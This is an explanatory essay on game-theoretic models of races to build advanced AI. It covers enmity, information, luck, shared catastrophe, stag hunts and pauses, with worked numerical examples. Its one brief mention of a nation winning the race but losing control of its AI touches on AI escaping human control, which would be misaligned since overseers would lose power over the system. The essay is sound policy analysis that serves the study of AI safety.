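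Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but whether it makes AGI safer depends on the size of the market. Below the critical size, extra resources lower the risk of doom, since firms use some of them for safety. Above it, extra resources raise the risk. Timing probably has something to do with this. Firms that expect to gain from AGI are in a hurry for it, and with more resources they can reach it sooner while still spending more on safety. Firms that expect to lose from it have some reason to hold back and delay it, but holding back achieves less when their rivals are well funded. (The simpler model has no timing, and more resources always make its firms safer.)

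These results concern the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives. That risk can fall even as the risk over the next decade rises. Suppose extra computing power cuts the risk once AGI arrives from 10% to 8% but raises the chance that AGI arrives within ten years from 50% to 80%. The chance of a catastrophe within those ten years then rises from 5% to 6.4%.

Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can work on both safety and new capabilities. Restricting everyone's computing power could backfire in a market with few firms. In the model, a government project that puts safety first would also help, partly because it could encourage private competitors to be more careful.

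### Which results need a fixed pool

The claim that more firms mean more risk depends heavily on assuming that they share a fixed pool of resources. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also describes the result as a shift of that pool towards speed. In the last column of the table, each firm has 1 unit of its own, however many rivals it has. Going from two firms to five then raises the risk from 4.0% to 5.7%, instead of to 14.0%. Most of the increase with a shared pool comes from splitting the safety budget among more firms, so the winner has spent little on safety. With separate budgets, the risk never reaches 10% in this example, and success stays worth having however many firms join.

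The reason for racing at a loss requires the danger to be high and a firm's rivals to carry on without it, but it doesn't itself require a fixed pool.

One of the same economists had earlier found that more competitors could make a race safer. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, gives firms no budget to divide. Each simply chooses how few restraints to put on its technology. Fewer restraints make the technology more competitive, but a catastrophe follows if any firm goes past some unknown danger point. The firms all end up with the same restraints, because one that was more careful than the rest would lose ground without making anybody safer. The level depends only on the firm that values winning most. A given level of restraint can last only if:

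$$\frac{N-1}{N^2}\cdot\frac{v}{1+v/N}\cdot\alpha \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

Here *v* is how much that firm values winning, as a multiple of what it would lose in a catastrophe, and *α* measures how decisive a technological advantage is. The left side measures the firm's temptation to loosen its restraints. On the right, *ε* is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when the most reckless firm loosens its restraints by 1%.

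If winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe, and *α* is 1, the left side is about 0.024 for two firms and 0.016 for five. The temptation is a third weaker with five firms because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner. The danger is greatest with two firms as long as winning is worth less than avoiding catastrophe. If winning is worth more, adding a third firm increases the danger.

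Whether breaking up or merging AI companies would reduce risk therefore depends on where a new competitor gets its resources. Experienced researchers and advanced chips are scarce in any one year, so a new laboratory must take some from existing ones. Over several years, investors can pay for more chip factories and train more people, so the assumption of a fixed supply becomes less reliable.

### Why a company might be careful anyway

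Executives and staff would die in a catastrophe too, and bankruptcy law can't protect them from that. But putting a dollar value on their lives adds little to the company's expected loss. At $10 million each, the lives of 5,000 employees are worth $50 billion, so a 1% risk of losing them adds only $0.5 billion to an existing expected loss of $10 billion. Valuing the lives of ten top executives at $10 billion each would add another $1 billion.

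People don't always think about their own deaths this way. Polborn retells how Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, resolved to stop if the chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere was above about three in a million, even though Germany might then have built the bomb first. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work went on. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy", because the real danger was that the physicists had chosen the wrong model. An early hydrogen bomb later yielded two and a half times what its designers had calculated.

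Fear of death can restrain a company only if its leaders judge the danger correctly and believe that holding back would reduce it. In Polborn's model, every competitor suffers the catastrophe, yet they all drop their restraints if a small technological advantage is decisive enough, even when they value winning very little compared with surviving.

Reputation gives a company another reason to be careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that fierce competition should lead firms to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, because customers value reliable products and safety is hard to separate from quality. But it also cites signs that firms neglect catastrophic risks, including reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

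Customers can punish a company only for failures that they notice and survive. Reputation should therefore encourage caution most when small, visible accidents warn of larger ones with the same causes. A company that would lose $50 billion of business after a $10 billion accident has reason to take more care than the harm alone would justify. But a $1 trillion company that caused a $100 trillion catastrophe could lose at most $1 trillion, even counting lost business as well as damages.

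Some people who worry about AI risk argue that a cautious company should join the race, because others will build the technology anyway. Suppose four companies are equally likely to reach AGI first, and each would run a 10% risk of catastrophe if it did. If a company that would run only a 2% risk replaces one of them, the overall risk falls to 8%. If it joins as a fifth with an equal chance of winning, the overall risk is 8.4%. But if its arrival makes the other four hurry and raises their risk above 12%, the overall risk is higher than the original 10%.

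This calculation also assumes that only the winner's system matters. If all the companies eventually build AGI and any of them can cause a catastrophe independently, four companies that each run a 10% risk create a total risk of 34.4%. Adding the careful company raises it to 35.7%. A cautious winner therefore has to stop the others from building dangerous systems or persuade them to adopt its methods.

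The company must also stay cautious while it competes. A lead makes this easier, since a company that is a year ahead can spend six extra months on safety and still finish first. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, as UChicago Harris describes it, a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly leads its rivals to slow down too. Rivals would have to be able to check that the firm was keeping its commitment, and the firm would have to keep it even when they came close to overtaking it. Every company can claim to be the careful one, and if all of them join the race for that reason, most may be no safer than the companies they hoped to displace.

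## Enmity: how fear of a rival's victory raises the risk accepted

A company that loses a race to build advanced AI loses a market, but a government may fear that its country would lose its independence. The government may then accept risks that AI's benefits alone would not justify. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this effect in a few equations, which later researchers extended.

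In the model, several teams, which could be companies or countries, race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI affects the outcome. It causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

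Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*. The team's enmity, *e*, is how much worse it rates a rival's safe victory than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams with an enmity above 1, which would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory.

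Enmity is also a kind of risk tolerance. If a rival is certain to win safely, a team that lets it win has an expected payoff of 1 − *e*. If the team could instead win by running a risk *p* of disaster, its expected payoff would be 1 − *p*, so it would accept any risk up to *e*. A government with an enmity of 0.5 would consider a coin toss between its own victory and disaster no worse than letting its rival win safely. Few people would openly defend that view if the disaster were human extinction.

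### How the laggard limits the leader's safety

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*₁, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety below *s*₁ − Δ. It could then expect a payoff of almost *s*₁ − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*₁, because the leader's AI is safe with probability *s*₁. Overtaking is worthwhile if:

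$$s_1 - \Delta > (1-e)s_1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s_1 > \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, the highest at which the laggard has no reason to overtake it. If Δ/*e* is above 1, the leader chooses complete safety. This matches the formula in the paper.

If Δ is 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 60%, and at 0.2 it is zero. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6 instead of 0.4 when enmity is 0.5, the laggard's expected payoff would be 0.3 from accepting defeat but almost 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake.

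The *e* in this formula is the laggard's enmity. Even a leader that didn't mind losing would cut its precautions, because otherwise the laggard would cut its own further and win with a more dangerous system. A leading country therefore has a selfish reason to make its victory less frightening to its rival. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging into joint projects.

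Even low enmity can be dangerous in a close race. If Δ is 0.01 and enmity is 0.05, the leader's safety is again 0.2 and the risk is 80%. Neither team would accept more than a 5% risk to beat a safe rival. But once both have cut their precautions, letting the rival win is no longer safe. The leader's expected payoff is then 0.2 and the laggard's is 0.19. If the leader could win with complete safety, the payoffs would be 1 and 0.95. The laggard can't credibly promise to allow that, because if the leader took every precaution, the laggard could overtake it and expect almost 0.99.

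### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and *μ*. Since dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. They work out the risk when no team knows any team's capability, when each team knows only its own, and when every team knows everyone's.

If the teams have no information, each of the *n* teams has the same chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The two effects balance at a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1. The table applies the paper's formulas for all three cases.

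| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 22% |

(The zeros come from assuming that a team can achieve complete safety, which no real developer can promise.)

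The risk falls as capability matters more, because cutting corners then does less to help a team win. Adding teams usually raises the risk. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the danger grows as the gap between the top two teams narrows, and that gap averages a third of the capability range with two teams and a sixth with five. Adding teams does not raise the risk in the last two rows, where each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams cut corners in those cases, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

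In this model, the risk is never higher when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would change who wins. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the other numbers. If both enmity and *μ* are low, as in the first row, it is safer for them to know everyone's.

### Adding luck

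In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Research also involves luck, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the team with the lower score some chance of winning. They call the importance of a lead "decisiveness", or *m*. A team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 5 and 98% if *m* is 20.

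The original formula, Δ/*e*, describes only one equilibrium of the game without luck. In others, the laggard cuts its precautions more than it has reason to and the leader has to follow, with its safety falling as low as Δ. The version with luck has only one equilibrium, in which the leader's safety approaches Δ/*e* as *m* increases without limit. This helps to justify the original formula.

Luck makes a close race safer. In the original model, two teams with equal and known capabilities take no precautions at any enmity above zero. When luck is included, the equations of Emery-Xu and colleagues give each team a safety of 2/(*me*), up to 1. If *m* is 5, the risk is 60% at an enmity of 1 and 20% at an enmity of 0.5. If *m* is 10, the risks are 80% and 60%.

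States can therefore be expected to cut more corners as a technology gets closer to completion and the remaining steps become clear. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this pattern in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American government could forecast how long the work would take. It greatly increased its spending and later tested a bomb despite Edward Teller's earlier fear that it might ignite the atmosphere.

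Revealing capabilities can also make a race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in their main example. When a state can see that it is far behind, it may stop competing. Their example of the opposite is the missile race of the 1950s, when the Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States rushed to build missiles, and in 1961 discovered that it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. (This shows how fear leads to haste, but says little about how haste affects safety.)

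Secrecy does further harm if rivals might otherwise agree to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, so each can respond to what the other does. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises its results as showing that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. Ignorance about capabilities is therefore a much less attractive safety policy than the original model suggests.

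### When the laggard catches up

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), examines whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. In its model, two states gradually learn about a technology, and in each period they can use what they have or wait until they understand it better. A state that has learned more can achieve the same performance with less risk. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −*e* if it loses, and both states receive −1 if there is a disaster.

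A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how a laggard's decision to use its technology early can depend on its enmity, *e*. Suppose the laggard expects a 75% chance of losing if both sides wait. Using its technology now would have a 40% chance of ending the race, including an 11% chance of disaster. Acting now therefore reduces its expected loss from the rival winning by 0.4 × 0.75*e*. At an enmity of 0.5, that reduction is 0.15, more than the 0.11 it expects to lose from a disaster, so it acts. At an enmity of 0.3, the reduction is only 0.09, so it waits.

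Suppose the laggard catches up. It has an even chance of winning if both sides wait, and it understands the technology well enough to achieve the same performance with a 1% chance of disaster. It will try at either level of enmity, since it saves 0.10 if enmity is 0.5 and 0.06 if enmity is 0.3. Catching up therefore reduces the risk it accepts from 11% to 1% at the higher level of enmity, but raises it from zero to 1% at the lower.

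The same pattern holds in the full model. When enmity is high and the laggard is capable enough to have a real chance of winning, the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is too weak to win by cutting corners, catching up makes the race more dangerous. But in the original model, the risk is always greatest when the teams are level, because the laggard can't learn to do the same thing more safely by waiting.

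*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that safety research can backfire by encouraging states to use technologies they would otherwise avoid. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, states avoid the most powerful version of a technology when each attempt has more than about a 20% chance of disaster, but always use it when the chance is below about 17%. Reducing the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall risk, which lowering enmity never does.

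### What enmity contains

These models treat enmity as a single number, but a government might fear a rival's victory for several reasons. Its country might lose wealth as foreign companies take over its markets. The rival might use its power to dominate the country. The government might also dislike what the rival would do with that power elsewhere, or believe the rival's AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

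The wealth a country loses to a rival is mostly a transfer. If country A loses $1 trillion of business to country B, B gains roughly that much, so a planner who counts everyone equally has no reason to care who wins. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies the same reasoning to companies. A rule that holds every laboratory to the same pace doesn't change their chances of winning the prize, so the contest for it doesn't affect their joint payoff.

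When one country dominates another, part of the loser's loss is the winner's gain, and the rest is a loss to the world. Suppose that, compared with its own safe victory, country A would lose 200 units in a catastrophe and 60 if country B won safely, while the whole world would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. A's enmity is then 60/200, or 0.3, so it would accept up to a 30% risk of catastrophe to prevent B's certain, safe victory. If B's people would gain 60 from winning, the world would lose nothing, and the planner would accept no risk to prevent B's victory. If they would gain only 40, perhaps because B would rule A brutally, the world would lose 20, and the planner would accept a risk of up to 20/1,000, or 2%.

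A planner acting for the whole world might share some of a government's fear, but not all of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, distinguish the claim that racing serves a nation's interests from the claim that the nation ought to race. The second claim requires the nation's victory to be much better for the world than a rival's. A government can easily confuse the two claims, because the people judging whether a rival's victory would be worse for the world are also the ones who would lose power if it happened.

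Dislike of a rival's values is harder to count. Americans may dread a Chinese victory as much as Chinese people dread an American one, and if the two groups were equally large, their preferences would cancel out. The rest of humanity might still prefer one outcome. A planner who counted freedom and human rights as goods in themselves could also conclude that one victory was worse, even if most people were indifferent. The models leave open the moral choice of whether to count only what people want or also what is good for them.

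Enmity shouldn't include a belief that the rival is less safe, since *e* compares only safe victories. If A's AI would carry a 5% risk and B's a 15% risk, the planner would also want A to win, provided that racing didn't push A's risk above 15%. But A and B can't both be right that the other is more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may take more care than autocracies to avoid disasters, as they do to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy that faces a careless autocracy responds by cutting its own precautions.

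Enmity also creates an externality, because each state ignores the harm that its victory would do to the other. Stafford and colleagues consider disasters that would harm only the state that caused them, such as crashes of a badly designed military aircraft. Even then, both states can end up taking more risk than they would like. A treaty that made each state pay for its own disasters would not cover the harm done by its victory.

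### Would the winner dominate?

The case for high enmity rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other areas large enough to achieve complete world domination. In a 2024 forecast quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He warns that in the race to AGI, "the free world's very survival will be at stake." The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all.

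These fears are reasonable if the advantage would last. Past dictatorships have fallen to foreign armies, revolts or quarrels among their leaders. A state with complete military superiority and AI to monitor its people might be safe from all of these. If so, its victory could deprive every later generation of political freedom, and even a world planner who cared about those generations might accept considerable risk to prevent it. But the planner would also have to consider what any other government would do with the same unchecked power, including one that was democratic when it won.

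Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain such an advantage. AI may improve gradually, so that being one step ahead is never enough to defeat a rival. A system at level 30 might defeat one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, which better software can't immediately produce if robotics and manufacturing progress more slowly.

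A large lead may also be hard to keep. Rivals can train their own systems on the outputs of the leader's systems, or steal the leader's model weights, the numbers that encode what a system has learned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at levels 2 to 3 on a five-level scale of security, where the highest level would stop the most capable state attackers. A rival that feared permanent defeat could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

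The main reply is that AI could speed up its own development. If each system found better ways to train the next, a lead of a few months might become enormous before rivals could copy or steal the improvements. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is possible and treat the size of future leads as an open question.

Nuclear weapons make domination harder still, since even a much stronger state can't safely coerce a country that can destroy its cities. Analysts disagree about whether this protection would survive AI, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Some worry that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that countermeasures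 could defeat such methods, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

Whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage matters because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, defeat is much less frightening if the losers can catch up later. Suppose a government's enmity would be 0.9 if the winner gained a decisive advantage and 0.05 if it didn't. Its overall enmity is 0.135 if it thinks a decisive advantage has a 10% chance, and 0.475 if it thinks the chance is 50%. With the gap of 0.2 used earlier, that increase in enmity raises the risk of disaster from zero to 58%.

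Only what governments believe about a decisive advantage affects this calculation. A government that overestimates the chance will take too much risk even by its own standards, and better evidence could correct it. Rendall and colleagues note that unfounded fears of a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis. They add that a country might win the race and still lose control of its AI, in which case it would have escaped domination by its rival only to lose power to a machine. (How much a catastrophe worse than defeat would restrain a race is a separate question, and later models address it directly.)

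Weak security and easy copying are good reasons to doubt that anyone could dominate the world, and they lower enmity, but they don't necessarily make a race safer. They also narrow the gap between leader and laggard, and the leader's safety depends on the ratio of that gap to enmity, Δ/*e*. If copying halved the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.25, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4 and the risk of disaster at 60%.

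## When a shared catastrophe restrains a race and when it does not

In the enmity models, countries race less when losing control of AI would do more damage, because they weigh their fear of a rival's victory against their fear of catastrophe. In the earlier example, country A would lose 60 units if its rival won safely and 200 in a catastrophe, so it would accept up to a 30% risk of catastrophe to prevent the rival's victory. If it would lose 400 units in a catastrophe, it would accept only a 15% risk. In some other models, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the race, while in others the prospect of a large enough catastrophe can stop it. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about what happens if an actor holds back.

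### Counting only the added risk

An actor that expects its rival to build dangerous AI anyway has little reason to count the full danger of its own project. If the rival's system would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and its own would carry a 12% risk, winning adds only 2 percentage points to the risk. The actor weighs those 2 points against everything it would gain by winning, which for a company could be the difference between huge profits and bankruptcy.

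Suppose that only the winner's system matters. An actor with an enmity of *e* would accept a risk of up to *e* to stop a rival from winning safely. If the rival's victory would itself carry a risk *r*, the actor will accept a risk of up to:

$$r + e(1-r)$$

A competitor with an enmity of 0.2 would accept a 20% risk of catastrophe to beat a rival whose system was perfectly safe, and a 28% risk if the rival's system carried a 10% risk.

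The rival can reason in the same way. If one actor runs a 20% risk, the other will accept up to 36% rather than lose, and the first will then accept up to 49%. Even at an enmity of 0.02, ten such steps would raise the acceptable risk from zero to 18%. These figures are upper limits and assume that taking more risk always wins the race. Small increases may therefore lead actors to a risk they would never have taken in one step.

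The argument is weaker if the loser also finishes its system and either system can cause the catastrophe. The actor's 12% risk then combines with the rival's 10% for a total of about 21%. The argument fails if the rival would have stopped had the actor stopped, because the actor's decision to race then accounts for all of the risk.

### A catastrophe that cancels out

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* applies the incremental argument to an extreme case. In the earlier example from this model, deployment lowered the leader's payoff by 1, a catastrophe lowered each country's payoff by 10, and the chance of safety was 90%. The leader gained from deploying only if the prize was worth more than about 2.2. Tan argues that the leader will deploy for a much smaller prize because it expects its rival to deploy if it doesn't.

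Again call the prize *V*, the cost of deployment *I*, the chance of safety *π* and each country's loss in a catastrophe *D*. If the winner takes everything, the two countries can expect:

$$\text{Leader: } \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I \qquad\qquad \text{Follower: } -(1-\pi)D$$

A country expects the same loss from catastrophe whether it leads or follows, so that loss doesn't affect which is better. Leading is better whenever the prize exceeds *I*/*π*, or about 1.1 in the example. Tan calls the range between 1.1 and 2.2 the "suicide region", where a country deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. With a prize of 1.5, the expected payoff is −0.65 for the leader and −1 for the follower.

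If a catastrophe cost each country 100 instead of 10, the leader could expect −9.65 and the follower −10. Leading is still better by 0.35, and countries still deploy once the prize exceeds 1.1. But the suicide region now extends from 1.1 to 12.2, so countries would deploy at an expected loss over a much wider range of prizes.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, because its rival also holds back for fear of retaliation. Waiting is therefore worth zero, and the prize for a first strike has to outweigh the whole expected loss, including the destruction that would follow if the strike failed. With the numbers above, the prize would have to exceed 2.2, or 12.2 if the destruction were ten times as bad.

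The cancellation also requires the danger to be the same whoever deploys. Suppose the prize is 1.5 and a country believes its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 80%. Its advantage from leading rises from 0.35 to 1.35, and to 10.35 if a catastrophe means a loss of 100. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". Those who fear catastrophe most may therefore have the strongest reason to hurry, if they trust themselves more than their rivals. If the country instead believes its rival's system is 95% likely to be safe, it would rather follow, and a worse catastrophe makes it still more reluctant to lead.

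Some people hope that a limited AI disaster would frighten countries into slowing down. Tan predicts that such warning shots will fail, because the winner would still take everything. That prediction follows if countries learn only that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. But they might also learn that their systems are less safe than they had thought. If the estimated chance of safety fell from 90% to 50%, countries would not deploy until the prize exceeded 2, since an unsafe system wins no prize.

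The model covers only leading and following, and leaves out the possibility that neither country deploys. At a prize of 1.5, each country would get zero if both waited, which is better than the leader's −0.65. If each were sure the other would wait, neither would want to deploy. Tan answers that the race is already under way, so a rival's acceleration is the default. That may be true, but the size of the catastrophe is irrelevant to a country's decision only if rivals do behave this way.

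### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. The name comes from a story about two suspects who are each tempted to betray the other. The two laboratories in the earlier example faced this dilemma. They both released their systems early, though both would have been better off if both had tested.

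In a stag hunt, each player prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. Two hunters can catch a stag together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who goes for the stag while the other chases rabbits gets nothing. Hunting the stag together and chasing rabbits separately are both Nash equilibria, though both hunters would rather have the stag.

Whether a shared catastrophe restrains an AI race depends on how great the danger is. The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows this with a simple model in which two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence. A safe victory gives the winner a payoff of *W* and the loser −*W*. The winner causes a catastrophe with probability *q*, in which case each side gets −*D*. If both build, each is equally likely to win, and if neither builds, both get zero.

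Suppose *W* is 1 and *D* is 9. One side's expected payoffs are then:

| What the two sides do | If the risk is 5% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Its rival builds alone | −1.40 | −2.60 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |

At a 5% risk, each side gains by building whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, a side that builds alone expects to lose, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Mutual restraint is stable when building alone is worse than nothing:

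$$(1-q)W - qD < 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{W}{W+D}$$

A risk just above 10% is therefore enough for deterrence if catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and a risk just above 1% is enough if it is 99 times as bad. The essay is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who claimed that deterrence could not work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". In this model, he would be right only if the benefit of victory were greater than the harm of catastrophe.

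Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even at very high risks. If a side's rival builds, building too raises that side's expected payoff by (1 − *q*)*W*. The catastrophe term, *D*, cancels out of this comparison, as Tan also found, but it counts in full if the rival doesn't build.

A side therefore needs some confidence in its rival before it will hold back. In this model, the probability that the rival will hold back must exceed:

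$$\frac{(1-q)W}{qD}$$

With the payoffs above, when the risk is 11%, a side must be about 90% sure that its rival will hold back before it is better off holding back too. When the risk is 20%, it needs to be only 44% sure, and if the catastrophe were ten times worse, that figure would fall to about 4%. A worse catastrophe can therefore make restraint much easier, although both sides racing always remains an equilibrium. When the risk is barely above the threshold, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, but a little doubt about the rival can be enough to end it.

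Fear of losing does not affect whether mutual restraint is stable, because neither side loses if both hold back. But it does affect how sure each side must be that the other will hold back. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, a side would need to be 71% sure if its loss from a rival's victory were 5, compared with 44% if the loss were 1. Making defeat less frightening would therefore help even where a pause is already an equilibrium.

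The model assumes that AI brings the two sides no combined benefit, because one side's gain is the other's loss. A planner acting for both would therefore accept no risk, but the two sides race at any risk below 10%. Suppose instead that any safe AI also gave each side a benefit of 1. Both would be better off racing than stopping if the risk were below 10%, so there would be no dilemma. They would face a prisoner's dilemma between 10% and about 18%, and a stag hunt above that.

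Katzke and Futerman (*The Manhattan Trap*, 2025) likewise conclude that a race to superintelligence resembles a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that the dangers of a race give states an extreme preference for mutual restraint, though their conclusion requires only a mild one. If they are right, governments should worry more about a rival's fear of being cheated than about its temptation to cheat. But a government that believed the risk was 5% and had the payoffs in the table would still think it was in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the true risk was.

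### When one state's pause lowers the danger

Racing remains an equilibrium in the essay's model partly because a side that holds back alone doesn't reduce the risk. Roussel and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, a state that pauses takes every precaution and falls behind, but it may still win, and if it does, its AI is safe. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe.

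The two states' choices also depend on the capability gap between them, how much better it is to win than to lose, how bad a catastrophe is compared with a safe victory, and how uncertain the technology is. Greater uncertainty gives the slower state a better chance of winning.

In a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable states, with an uncertainty of 0.1, the risk of catastrophe is 15% if neither pauses. If one pauses, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%, and the overall risk falls to 12.3%. Pausing lowers its chance of a safe victory by 24 percentage points and the risk of catastrophe by 2.7 points. The state will therefore pause alone if a catastrophe is more than about 8.9 times as bad as victory is good.

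Roussel and colleagues describe four strategic situations, which they call worlds. The table applies their formulas to equal states and to a race in which one state leads by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 the trailing state can gain by racing.

| Situation | Stable outcome | Cost of catastrophe, as a multiple of victory, if the states are equal | The same, if one leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
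| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both race or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

In Safe Harmony, the race ends even without trust if the potential catastrophe is bad enough. A clear lead makes this easier. A leader that pauses still has a 62% chance of beating a laggard that races, so it pauses even if it doesn't trust its rival. The laggard knows the leader will pause, so it only has to decide whether a small chance of overtaking the leader is worth the danger.

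Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins. Making defeat less harmful to the loser also lowers them.

In the model, each state chooses once between racing and pausing, and the race ends when either builds superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues argue from open letters, polls and government summits that states increasingly fear losing control. This evidence does suggest growing concern, but it can't show whether a government thinks a catastrophe would be twice or ten times as bad as victory would be good. For equal states, that ratio determines whether a pause requires trust.

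### Restraint when rivals can respond

Actors in a real race can watch each other and change course. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) compares a race in which countries choose once with one in which they choose repeatedly. In the model, one of two countries is certain to build AGI, and each decides whether to accelerate by giving less priority to safety.

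Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the country that builds it and 2 to the other, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. The country's expected gain from accelerating is 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 1.6. Accelerating also creates a danger, with an expected loss of *c* for each country. If the countries choose only once, mutual restraint is stable only when *c* exceeds 1.6, and when *c* is less than 1.6 they face a prisoner's dilemma.

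Now suppose that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year and that if either country accelerates, both will do so from then on. For simplicity, suppose too that their profits before AGI arrives are the same at either speed. Cheating helps a country only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, so the gain averages only 0.16. But both countries lose *c* no matter when AGI arrives. Restraint is therefore stable if *c* exceeds 0.16, a tenth of the earlier threshold. If AGI had a 50% chance of arriving each year, *c* would have to exceed 0.8, so the threat of retaliation deters cheating less when AGI is likely to arrive sooner.

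Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium in this model, however large *c* is, because a second hasty country adds nothing to the danger created by the first. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if the second country increased the risk. In the one-choice example, if the second country's haste lowered each country's payoff by more than 1.6 on top of *c*, that country would hold back even when its rival accelerated. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also suggests that adding risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

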